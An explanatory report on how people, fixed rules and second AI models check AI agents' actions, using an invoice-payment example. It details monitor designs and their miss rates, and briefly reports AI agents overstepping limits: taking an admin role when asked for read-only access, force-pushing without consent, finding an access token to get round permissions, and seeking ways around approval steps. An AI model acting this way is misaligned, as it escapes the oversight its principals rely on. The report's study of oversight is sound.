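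The evidence closest to office work comes from simulations. One is the email experiment. In another, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested agents on human resources and IT tasks, but the agents had to notice missing information or authority, which is a different skill from finding a wrong amount.

A firm could measure the detection rate using Luo and colleagues' method. It would take past invoices whose correct payment it knows, save the agent's first draft for each before the agent checks it, and record whether the self-check catches each wrong draft. The firm would need many invoices for a precise estimate. If the agent gets 2% of its drafts wrong, 1,000 invoices yield only about 20 errors. If the self-check catches 12 of those, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%.

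Planting errors in the drafts would be quicker, but it would probably make the self-check look better than it is. The planted mistakes would not be the agent's own, and Khullar and colleagues found that models judge mistakes by people and other models more strictly than their own.

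## How well people check the work of agents

A clerk who reviews the invoice agent's drafts has some advantages over the agent. The clerk didn't produce the draft, so has less reason to overlook its faults, and may know things that aren't in any database, such as the finance manager's promise to the supplier. But people are not especially good at supervising machines that are usually right, and researchers knew this long before language models existed.

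### Why people stop noticing

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. If the agent proposes paying $4,800 for the cartons, a clerk who would open the delivery record when working alone may approve the payment without doing so. Seeing the agent's figure first can also cause anchoring, in which the clerk's own judgement shifts towards it.

People also become less vigilant when a system is reliable. After several hundred correct payments, checking the next one closely feels like a waste of time, and usually is. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI for *Looks Fine to Me*. One described checking a system's work at first and later deciding, "Okay, I can offload this." Some users stopped checking deliberately when the work was unimportant. Others realised only afterwards that they had stopped, for example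 when an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

People also lose practice when their work is automated. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that machines take over the routine work and leave people to step in when the machines fail, which is the task they practise least. A clerk who matches a hundred invoices a day learns which suppliers tend to deliver short. After a year of approving an agent's matches instead, the clerk may have forgotten this, and a new clerk would never have learned it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this is now happening to people who supervise AI agents.

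A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Adding a person to a good system, or a system to a good person, can therefore lower the quality of the result. The AI may still have helped the people, because a clerk with an AI can do better than the clerk alone and still do worse than the AI alone.

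Those experiments predate today's agents, and some later results are more encouraging. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which people and agents working together outperformed agents working alone. In one of them, though, people and agents misunderstood each other in 65% of the cases that involved real users. The people in these studies could also steer the agent during the task. A clerk who receives a finished draft can only look for errors, and recent experiments suggest that people often miss them.

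### Code that looked fine

Dissanayake and colleagues followed their interviews with an experiment. They gave 36 people who knew at least basic Python, a programming language, six short tasks each to complete with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks. In two more, its code had an obvious fault that made the supplied tests fail. In the other two, its code had a silent defect, which made it wrong even though it passed the tests. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functionality.

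Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) in the first round of three tasks. After the researchers showed them how their solutions had performed, they fixed 18 of 35 (51%) in the second round.

Participants were usually confident when they failed. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the silent defect survived (79%), the participant rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Learning their first-round results barely changed this. A finance manager will therefore learn little when the clerk says they are sure.

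It might work better to ask the clerk how thoroughly they checked, if the manager knows how that clerk usually answers. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking about a point higher, on a five-point scale, for the task where they fixed the defect. Comparing ratings between people did not help, because people who generally gave high ratings did not check more.

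Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

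### Where the checking broke down

In one task, similar to accounting work, participants asked the agent for a program that calculates each member's total from a list of approved, refunded and cancelled charges. The program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, so a member who had paid $50 and received $50 back would still have a total of $50.

A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see this error immediately, provided they realised that the total should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal it. Testing a cancelled charge seems relevant but would not reveal it either, because the program handled cancelled charges correctly.

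Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each of the 71 tasks with silent defects. The last column illustrates each outcome with the refund task.

| Where the check ended | Tasks | What this could look like in the refund task |
|---|---|---|
| The participant relied on the supplied tests | 6 | Accepting the pass |
| The participant checked only in a general way | 23 | Rerunning the example, or asking the agent to "check" its code |
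| The participant tested the wrong risk | 5 | Entering a cancelled charge |
| The participant produced the evidence but misread it | 5 | Seeing a total of $50 and thinking it was right |
| The participant recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 | Changing the code without correcting the total |
| The participant fixed the defect | 28 | Subtracting the refund and getting zero |

Nearly all participants did some checking beyond the required tests. But in 29 of the 43 failures, the participant never examined a risk specific to the task. An invoice clerk would make the same mistake by checking the supplier's arithmetic but not the delivery record.

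Participants were no more likely to do extra checks in the second round than in the first, but they recognised the defect in 54% of tasks, up from 31%. Practice could explain part of the improvement, but the feedback may also have helped. One participant said the results made them suspect "a trap in the questions". An office clerk who never hears about missed errors does not have that reason to check more carefully.

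A visible failure may also make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the task came straight after one with an obvious fault, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure is only suggestive because it comes from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat it that way.

The overall rates depend heavily on which defects the researchers planted. Participants fixed the refund error in 9 of 12 cases. In another task, the program wrongly merged two classes when one started just as the other ended, and only 1 of 12 participants fixed this error. Some participants said they would have checked more carefully if the work had mattered.

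### A clearer display

If people miss errors because an agent's work is hard to follow, a better display might help. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. They used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research system in which an agent operates a web browser while a person watches, edits its plan or takes over. The system shows the agent's steps, summaries of those steps and screenshots.

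The first study used the existing display. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer.

The second study compared three ways to summarise a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a text summary linked its claims to screenshots, and a "specification" listed the requirements for the answer and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked summary and 65% with the specification. Each display came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain part of the difference.

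People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A list of steps encourages this mistake. The invoice agent might list "find the order, check the delivery, calculate the payment", which are the steps a careful clerk would follow, but it could still have misread 380 as 400 when checking the delivery.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display around the specification and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the agent's record. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the old display and four with the new one. Half of the eight answers were wrong.

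Participants took an average of 230 seconds to correctly reject a wrong answer with the new display and 271 seconds with the old one. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old, a difference too small to mean much. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new display because participants rejected none of the correct answers, compared with two when using the old one.

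The new display made participants more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. They rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.6 with the old display. With so few participants, nearly all the differences in the study, including the time saved, could be due to chance. The rise in confidence is an exception, but the range of its estimate only just excludes zero.

The green tick beside each completed requirement may have contributed. The researchers filled in the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met also got a tick. Hossain and colleagues' approval screen instead used facts from a monitor that did not rely on the agent's account. For the carton bill, a tick beside "quantity matches delivery" is useful only if the software that adds it checks the warehouse's record.

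### What a 97% approval rate can tell a firm

Outside the laboratory, the most widely available measure of human checking is how often people approve an agent's requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of the agent's permission requests, and Anthropic later put the figure at 97%. Anthropic argues that many users approve requests reflexively, though it concedes that most requests are probably safe and routine. It was also arguing for auto mode, its replacement for these requests.

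A high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer of a good agent would also approve nearly everything. In the symbols used earlier, where *e* is the share of decisions that are wrong, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate:

share approved = 1 − [*e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*]

Good and bad reviewers can have the same approval rate. If 3% of an agent's requests are wrong and the reviewer rejects all of those and no others, the approval rate is 97%. If 10% are wrong and the reviewer rejects three in ten of those and no others, the rate is also 97%. A reviewer who rejects 3% of requests at random, without reading any, has the same rate.

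The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have made fewer bad requests. Telling which happened requires knowing how many requests were bad, either by examining a sample afterwards or by planting errors, as Dissanayake and colleagues did.

Other figures from Anthropic give better evidence that people want to avoid these checks. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a permission request. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission requests. These users may have judged the risk sensibly, but they had stopped reviewing each action.

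Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, perhaps because they see plans less often than permission requests and find something in them to disagree with. The invoice clerk might also think harder about "380 of 400 cartons arrived. Pay for those, or hold the bill?" than about a button that says "approve $4,560".

The record of an approval is useful for establishing who authorised a payment. It doesn't show that the person compared the amount with anything.

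### When more reviews catch fewer errors

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) presents a model in which a firm can make the system less safe by sending more of the agent's actions to a person in the hope of missing fewer errors.

In the model, software called a guard gives each action proposed by a coding agent a risk score from 0 to 100. The guard allows the action if the score is below a threshold and otherwise sends it to a human reviewer. If the reviewer never tires, lowering the threshold never reduces the number of dangerous actions caught. When Turan ignored fatigue and treated a missed catastrophe as 50 times worse than a false alarm, the policy with the lowest total penalty was to send almost everything to the reviewer.

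Turan then assumed that the reviewer gets tired. Up to a capacity *C*, the reviewer catches every dangerous action. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each further request until it reaches 20%:

reliability at request ℓ = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 would have an 80% chance of catching a dangerous action at request 35 and a 20% chance from request 65 onwards.

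Safe requests cause the harm by using up attention the reviewer needs for dangerous ones. Suppose a firm has 125 invoices, and the 25 that look suspicious include every wrong payment. A clerk who tires in this way catches all the errors if the firm sends only those 25, but just under half on average if it sends all 125 in random order.

Turan ran the model on 125 actions, most of them chosen to be difficult, and varied the reviewer's capacity.

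| Requests before the reviewer tires | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

All the results in this table are simulated, and no person reviewed any actions. The guard's risk scores came from a real language model and fixed rules, but Turan decided which actions counted as dangerous and assumed the shape of the fatigue curve. In an experiment by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers caught fewer dangerous commands the longer a session lasted, which supports the direction of the curve but not these particular numbers. Turan also assumed, generously, that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake.

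The paper reports only moderate agreement about which actions are risky among three language models playing the roles of a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer. They scored 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Human reviewers may well disagree too, but this result doesn't measure how much.

Under the model, a firm still has a reason to send only some actions for review, but it has to decide which ones. In Turan's simulation, even the best policy for the reviewer with the largest capacity let through more than a fifth of the dangerous actions.

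### How much people can review

Software companies are already short of reviewers. Developers usually submit a change to a program as a "pull request", which a colleague reads before the change becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year.

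The developers roughly reached the target after ten months. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load about doubled. The median length of a change also rose from 35 lines to 61.

The company coped mainly by using software to review pull requests. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviews also became less detailed, and the share of pull requests with written comments from people fell from about 39% to about 21%.

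The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout but roughly doubled the number they approved without comment, as one would expect if people have a fixed amount of attention. However, neither an approval without comment nor a 97% approval rate proves carelessness, since a reviewer may read a change closely and find nothing to say.

The quality of the software did not obviously fall either. Developers did not reverse a larger share of the changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The reviews that people stopped doing may have caught little, or automated reviews may have replaced them successfully. But counting reversals and bug fixes misses defects that nobody has noticed yet and code that works now but will be hard to maintain. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly.

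Automated review may not make the remaining work manageable. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Those who used AI to help with reviews did not report less difficulty keeping up. This suggests that buying a review tool won't be enough, though it doesn't show that AI fails to help, because overloaded developers may be more likely to use it.

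In the same survey, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level matters such as a change's design and purpose. AI can make this shift possible by removing small errors before a person looks, or necessary when nobody has time to read every line. Similarly, a clerk whose software already matches the quantities could spend the time considering whether the firm should pay a disputed bill at all.

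Human review can also cost more than the language model an agent runs on. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* estimates that for a customer service agent in banking, human oversight often makes up 70% to 75% of the running costs that vary with the agent's workload, while the charge for using the language model makes up 20% to 25%. In another example, where the task is signing up new bank customers, McKinsey expects risk specialists and other experts to review 10% to 20% of cases.

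These are a consultancy's estimates for particular kinds of work, and McKinsey notes that the model costs far more for tasks such as writing code. If the estimates are roughly right, getting the language model free would cut a bank's variable costs for the agent by a quarter at most, while halving human oversight would cut them by more than a third. A manager under pressure to save money will therefore consider cutting human oversight first.

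Whether that is a mistake depends on how many errors the reviewers catch. In the invented month of 1,000 invoices, the clerk had to catch about 60% of the wrong payments for the review to break even. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed 39% of the silent defects across both rounds. Invoices may well be easier to check than code, but a firm that doesn't measure how many errors its reviewers catch could be paying for very little.

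### Designing the work for the reviewer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should give the needs of the person supervising an agent as much weight as the agent's abilities. They say current products show people a large amount of material in whatever form suits the agent, then expect them to follow it, judge each step and foresee the consequences. They also say that "oversight degrades the overseer", because using the agent gives people less practice at the work they are supposed to judge.

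The paper also describes how weak checking could make agents worse. Developers often use people's approval to train or evaluate an agent. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which are even easier to approve without thinking. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't show that it has happened to any particular agent.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that agents take actions instead of returning results for a person to evaluate, and that they are improving too quickly for people to adjust. Their slogan overstates the evidence for a lasting loss of skill, which includes developers' own accounts and early studies of other kinds of AI use. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, frequent users of agents were no worse at fixing defects than other people,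 and the group's overall success rate rose after a single round of feedback, though many individuals did no better. That small study can't rule out a slow decline over years of use, but it suggests that some poor checking can be fixed.

Mitchell and colleagues collect remedies from earlier research and add a few of their own, without testing them in the paper. Several would be easy to try on the invoices:

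- **Deciding first.** The clerk works out the payment from the order and the delivery record before seeing the agent's figure, which prevents anchoring. This takes about as long as doing the job by hand, so it makes sense only for large or unusual bills.
- **Grouping related actions.** The clerk reviews all of one supplier's payments together, which makes a duplicate bill easier to spot.
- **Practising without the agent.** Clerks regularly match some invoices themselves so that they keep the skill Bainbridge worried about.
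- **Limiting the load.** The firm gives reviewers breaks, rotates them between tasks and lets software handle comparisons that need no judgement.
- **Planting errors.** The firm slips known mistakes into the queue and counts how many the clerk catches.

Developers in Newman and colleagues' survey favoured measures that improve the work before it reaches the reviewer. They wanted companies to make time for reviewing and to write down what experienced staff know, so that AI tools can use it. They also wanted people to check their own changes more before submitting them. For the carton bill, the company could require the agent to attach the delivery record and point out the missing 20 cartons before the clerk looks at it. The survey recorded developers' opinions about what helps and didn't count errors.

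Planting errors is the only remedy on the list that measures the detection rate directly, and it also gives clerks the feedback that seemed to help in the experiment. The firm would have to ensure that no planted payment could reach the bank. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which an employer could use to judge staff. A clerk who expects a penalty for each planted error they miss may start refusing anything slightly odd, leaving the firm with more false alarms to handle.

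## Checks by rules and by a second model

Accounts departments have long had one person prepare a payment and another release it, a practice accountants call separation of duties. The second person can then catch a wrong amount, or a bill from a supplier that the first person invented.

A firm can divide an agent's work in the same way. The invoice agent would have a login that can create payments but not release them. Their release would depend on a rule in the payment system, a second AI model or a person. This fails if the agent finds another login that can release payments, as the coding agent at PocketOS found an access token.

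*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason for separating the reviewer from the main agent in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI optimises the main agent to complete its user's task, which can lead it to look for ways around an approval step. The reviewer only has to decide whether one proposed action should run. OpenAI can also test and improve the reviewer separately.

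### What a fixed rule can judge

A fixed rule compares values that a computer can read. For example, a payment system can reject a transfer above a set limit, a payee who isn't on the list of approved suppliers, or an amount higher than the purchase order. The rule applies the same way to every payment, costs almost nothing to run, and gives the same result however the agent explains the payment.

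Rules can settle even complicated questions of permission if somebody has written the policy formally. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models 1,215 access requests from public examples for two policy systems, OpenFGA and Cedar. The best model answered 99.1% of them correctly. But the correct answers came from the policy systems themselves, so a firm that already has such a system would gain nothing by asking a model instead.

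Most instructions are less precise. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared security rules that developers had written in plain language for Claude Code with the product's built-in permission settings. The settings could enforce 16.6% of the rules by an automated count, and a comparison with human labels suggested that even this figure was too high. A setting can block a particular command, file or web domain. It can't inspect content, as it would need to do to enforce a rule such as "never commit secrets" (never save passwords or keys with the code), and it can't always express a complete condition. The finance manager's promise to the carton supplier would be equally hard to turn into a payment rule.

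### Comparing an action with outside facts

Some checks depend on facts that the agent did not produce, such as the warehouse's delivery count. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes software as a partial exception among the jobs agents do, because another program can test the result and errors surface quickly. In law, by contrast, a qualified practitioner has to assess the work.

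The most useful thing to know when checking an action may be what it would do. For example, the same command to clear out old files and rebuild a program might delete only temporary files in one project but delete the source code in another.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that runs each command in a sandbox and records its effects. A second model then checks a short report of those effects against the user's request. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the sandbox to its earlier state.

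Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 dangerous tasks, each paired with a harmless one that used the same request and command. When the second model could read the whole conversation but not the command's effects, 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm, and the model blocked the necessary command in 61.8% of the harmless ones. When the model also received a report of the effects, these figures fell to 7.8% and 1.0%. When it had to predict the effects instead, harm fell to 3.9%, but it still blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks. Observing the effects therefore mainly helped the model recognise when a command was safe.

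The results also depended on who judged the effects and when. Another system in the comparison showed the agent a summary of its changes after each command and left the agent to undo any damage. With this system, 35.3% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm.

Wu and colleagues designed these tasks so that the command's text would not reveal the danger, which favours a system that observes effects. Caper also can't reverse anything that leaves the sandbox, so a firm couldn't test a $4,560 payment by sending it. The nearest equivalent is a pending payment with a preview of the supplier's account. If the preview showed that the firm had already paid for the same cartons, the check would catch the duplicate.

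### What a second model adds

A second model can compare an action with an instruction written in ordinary language. Anthropic describes a case in which somebody asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. Claude Code's auto mode, which uses a second model, caught the mismatch. A fixed rule against administrative roles would have stopped this action too, but it would also have stopped people who needed such a role.

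Models differ greatly in how well they make such judgements. Jing and colleagues wrote scenarios in which the same operation, such as a refund, appeared both with and without valid permission. Two of the eight set-ups they tested judged all 160 cases correctly, while another allowed 58 of the 80 forbidden operations.

Adding a reviewer can do more harm than good. On the 1,215 access requests, the best model wrongly approved one and wrongly refused ten. When Jing and colleagues also required a second model to approve each request, the pair made no wrong approvals but refused another 171 legitimate requests. With that mix of requests, the extra reviewer would be worthwhile only if a wrong approval did more than 171 times as much harm as a wrong refusal.

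Software may also block an action because the reviewing model gave no usable decision, rather than because the model decided to refuse. When Jing and colleagues asked one small model for a detailed, structured review, at least 117 of its 160 responses contained no decision that the software could use. The software blocked the operation each time, so counting only blocked actions would have made the model look very cautious. Forcing the model to answer in a fixed format fixed this, though some of its decisions were still wrong.

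Second models seem to be worse at finding mistakes in finished work than at spotting dangerous actions. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 changes to a program. All the changes had passed the standard tests, but 55 failed stricter ones. The models accepted 65% to 78% of those 55 at a low effort setting, and still accepted 45% to 51% at high effort.

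These mistakes were hard to catch by design, because the standard tests had already missed them. For 32 of the 55, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked, so the figures may understate how well the models did. Shen's company also makes a product that uses this kind of review. The reviews cost an average of about nine cents each with the most expensive model and half a cent with the cheapest. At similar prices, a firm could afford to have every invoice reviewed, but a pass wouldn't prove that the amount is right.

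### How auto mode combines rules with a model

Anthropic has published the design of auto mode and measurements of how often it fails. Each action that the agent proposes goes through up to four steps:

1. Fixed rules allow actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files. They also allow actions that the user has specifically permitted, such as running a tool that tidies the layout of code. Auto mode ignores permissions so broad that they would let the agent run any code.
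2. Another rule allows changes to files inside the project, because the user can review them in the project's version history.
3. Everything else, including most system commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, which is a model that sorts actions into "allow" and "block". It first gives a quick yes-or-no answer without reasoning, and its instructions tell it to block if in doubt.
4. If the quick answer is to block, the same model looks again and reasons about the action before making the final decision.

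Anthropic's results from March 2026 show why it added the second look.

| What Anthropic measured | Quick filter alone | With the second look |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms among 10,000 real actions by the company's own users | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses among 52 real cases where the agent overreached | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses among 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second look removes most of the false alarms but lets through some dangerous actions that the quick filter had caught. Nobody has measured these rates on invoices, but if they applied to 1,000 invoices of which 20 were wrong, the quick filter would stop about 83 correct payments and catch 19 wrong ones. With the second look, the check would stop about 4 correct payments and catch 17 wrong ones. If missing two more wrong payments is too expensive, a firm could instead send everything the quick filter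 flags to a clerk.

Developers often prefer fewer false alarms. OpenAI accepted slightly more misses when it trained a model to review code, because people bypass a check that is slow or noisy.

The 17% figure is also imprecise because it comes from about nine misses in 52 cases. The true rate for such cases could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

### Why the checker doesn't see the agent's reasons

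Auto mode's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic withholds the explanations because the agent might justify an action persuasively but mistakenly, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved it earlier. The classifier could then make the same mistake.

Anthropic also removes the results of tool calls from the classifier's input, because a web page or file the agent has read might contain planted instructions. When Anthropic gave the classifier both the explanations and the results, it performed worse on the cases of overreach. The classifier had the fewest misses when it received only the tool calls, but without the user's messages it blocked things users had plainly asked for.

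If the agent cancels a computing job that the user never named, the classifier sees too little to tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. This would be a serious problem for invoices. A checker with the same design would receive the finance manager's instruction to pay valid invoices and the proposed payment of $4,560, but not the delivery count. It could judge whether the agent may pay this supplier but not whether the amount is right. A firm that wants both checks would have to let the checker retrieve the purchase order and delivery record itself instead of relying on the agent's summary.

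### When vague consent passes for permission

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request), and the agent tries to force-push, which can overwrite the project's shared history. The user never mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, the classifier treated the user's approval of a similar earlier action as permission for the new one.

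The finance manager might likewise write, "Please sort out the carton bill." She could mean paying $4,560, writing to the supplier, or finding out what happened to the other 20 cartons. She approved a short payment last month, but that doesn't show which she means now.

Anthropic tried to fix these misses by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found caused more problems than it solved. The firm can avoid some of the misses by requiring more specific permission. If the manager has to enter an invoice number and an amount, a fixed rule can compare them with the payment, and no model has to interpret what she meant.

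### The experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that compared auto mode with people. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study but did not tell them which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command would not run even if the tester approved it.

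The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making it the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a bad command could not have destroyed any of their work. Developers might read more carefully when their own files are at risk. People can also do much better when judging requests is their main task. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers refused 45% of forbidden requests even when they saw only a short description. The 13.6% is therefore better evidence of how people handle requests while doing something else, as most people do, than of how well they can check them.

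Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It used a model to grade how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

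These percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs in ordinary use. Users also chose their own mode. If they tended to keep manual approval for riskier work, those sessions would contain more harm even if both checks were equally good. The difference is in the same direction as in the experiment, but this comparison can't show how much of it auto mode caused.

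Outside evidence is more limited. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with artificial cases built to get past it, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode on another set of 682 tasks and found that 14.8% ended in harm, compared with 19.7% for an agent with no approval step. However, they used other companies' models as both the agent and the classifier, so this did not test the product Anthropic sells.

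Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reads every request, and it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. However, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan started in auto mode by November 2026. Most users will therefore start with the automated check.

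### How often models make the same mistakes

Separation of duties helps less if the second checker tends to make the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured this tendency using 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. In a second dataset, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

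The same paper used some models to grade others. The graders overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it too.

Choosing a very different model as the checker may help. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared the writing of 38 models using file compression. If compressing two models' texts together saves a lot of space, the texts share many patterns. Tieman and Markou then checked whether pairs of models with similar writing also gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated tests.

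Tieman and Markou measured shared errors on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. The most similar pairs averaged 0.167 and the most dissimilar 0.086, so even very different models shared more errors than chance would predict. Comparing only the meaning of the models' texts did not reveal the difference between the two groups. They have not tested whether choosing dissimilar models makes a system of checks more reliable.

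A firm cannot work out from these figures how many of the agent's mistakes a second model would catch. Anthropic's experiment with testers does allow a similar calculation for one pair of checks, auto mode's classifier and a human tester. Auto mode allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers blocked only 6 of those. They would have blocked about 16 if what they caught had been independent of what the classifier caught. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. A person who clicks through requests would therefore have added almost nothing, although a careful reviewer might have added much more.

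### Dividing the checks by stakes

Firms can save the more demanding checks for actions that could do serious or lasting damage. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within a sandbox and needed no review. A second model reviewed the other 720, approving 713 and refusing 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and asked the user about the other three. With manual approval, a person would have had to answer all 720 requests.

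The reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach in a separate test, but Trębacz and colleagues warn that it can be misled and offers no guarantee. It also never checks actions inside the sandbox, so the arrangement's safety depends on the sandbox's limits.

Some actions should be off limits however good the checker is. Anthropic designed auto mode's classifier so that it never approves certain actions, such as sending a user's code or passwords to an outside service. A user who wants to do this has to run the command themselves or leave auto mode.

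For the invoice agent, a firm might divide the checks like this:

| What the agent proposes | What a mistake could cost | Check before it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Reading invoices, orders and delivery records | Very little, if the agent can't change them | A rule gives the agent read-only access |
| Creating a pending payment | A few minutes to cancel it | A rule checks that the supplier is on the approved list |
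| Paying an existing supplier up to $1,000 | Up to $1,000, if the firm can't recover it | A rule requires the three documents to match and looks for an earlier payment for the same goods |
| Emailing a supplier about missing goods | A misunderstanding or an unwanted promise | A second model compares the message with the manager's instructions |
| Paying $4,560 for the 380 cartons | The payment itself or a dispute with the supplier | A second model looks for problems, then a clerk decides |
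| Changing a supplier's bank details | Every later payment to that supplier | The agent has no permission, so one person makes the change and another confirms it with the supplier |

The rules should run first because they need little computing power and are consistent, and the second model should not be able to override them. When a payment reaches the clerk, the screen should first show that only 380 of the 400 cartons arrived, and then show the second model's opinion. Otherwise, the clerk may simply agree with the model.

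The $1,000 limit applies to each payment separately, so it also needs a cap on the day's total. If the agent misread a batch of invoices and the documents still appeared to match, it could make forty wrong payments of $900 and lose $36,000 without reaching the limit. Once the day's payments reached the cap, any more would wait for a clerk.

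## Who is answerable for a wrong decision

Suppose a fraudster breaks into the packaging supplier's email account and sends the firm a corrected bill for the 380 cartons. The quantity and the amount, $4,560, are right, but the bank account is the fraudster's. The invoice agent has permission to update supplier records, so it saves the new account and pays into it. The firm has lost $4,560, and the real supplier still wants its money.

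The fraudster is most to blame, but the police may never find him. The firm, its staff and the company that built the agent then have to work out which of them must explain the payment and who bears the loss.

### Four kinds of responsibility

People use "responsible" to mean at least four different things. A person can be responsible for a task because a manager assigned it to them. They are accountable for a decision if they have to explain it and bear its consequences. They are morally to blame if they deserve criticism for it, for instance because they were careless. A person or firm is legally liable if the law can make them pay compensation or accept a penalty.

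Blame for a mistake, the duty to explain it and the duty to pay for it often fall on different people. A finance director who did nothing wrong may have to explain a new clerk's mistake to the board, and an insurer may have to pay for a car crash it had no part in.

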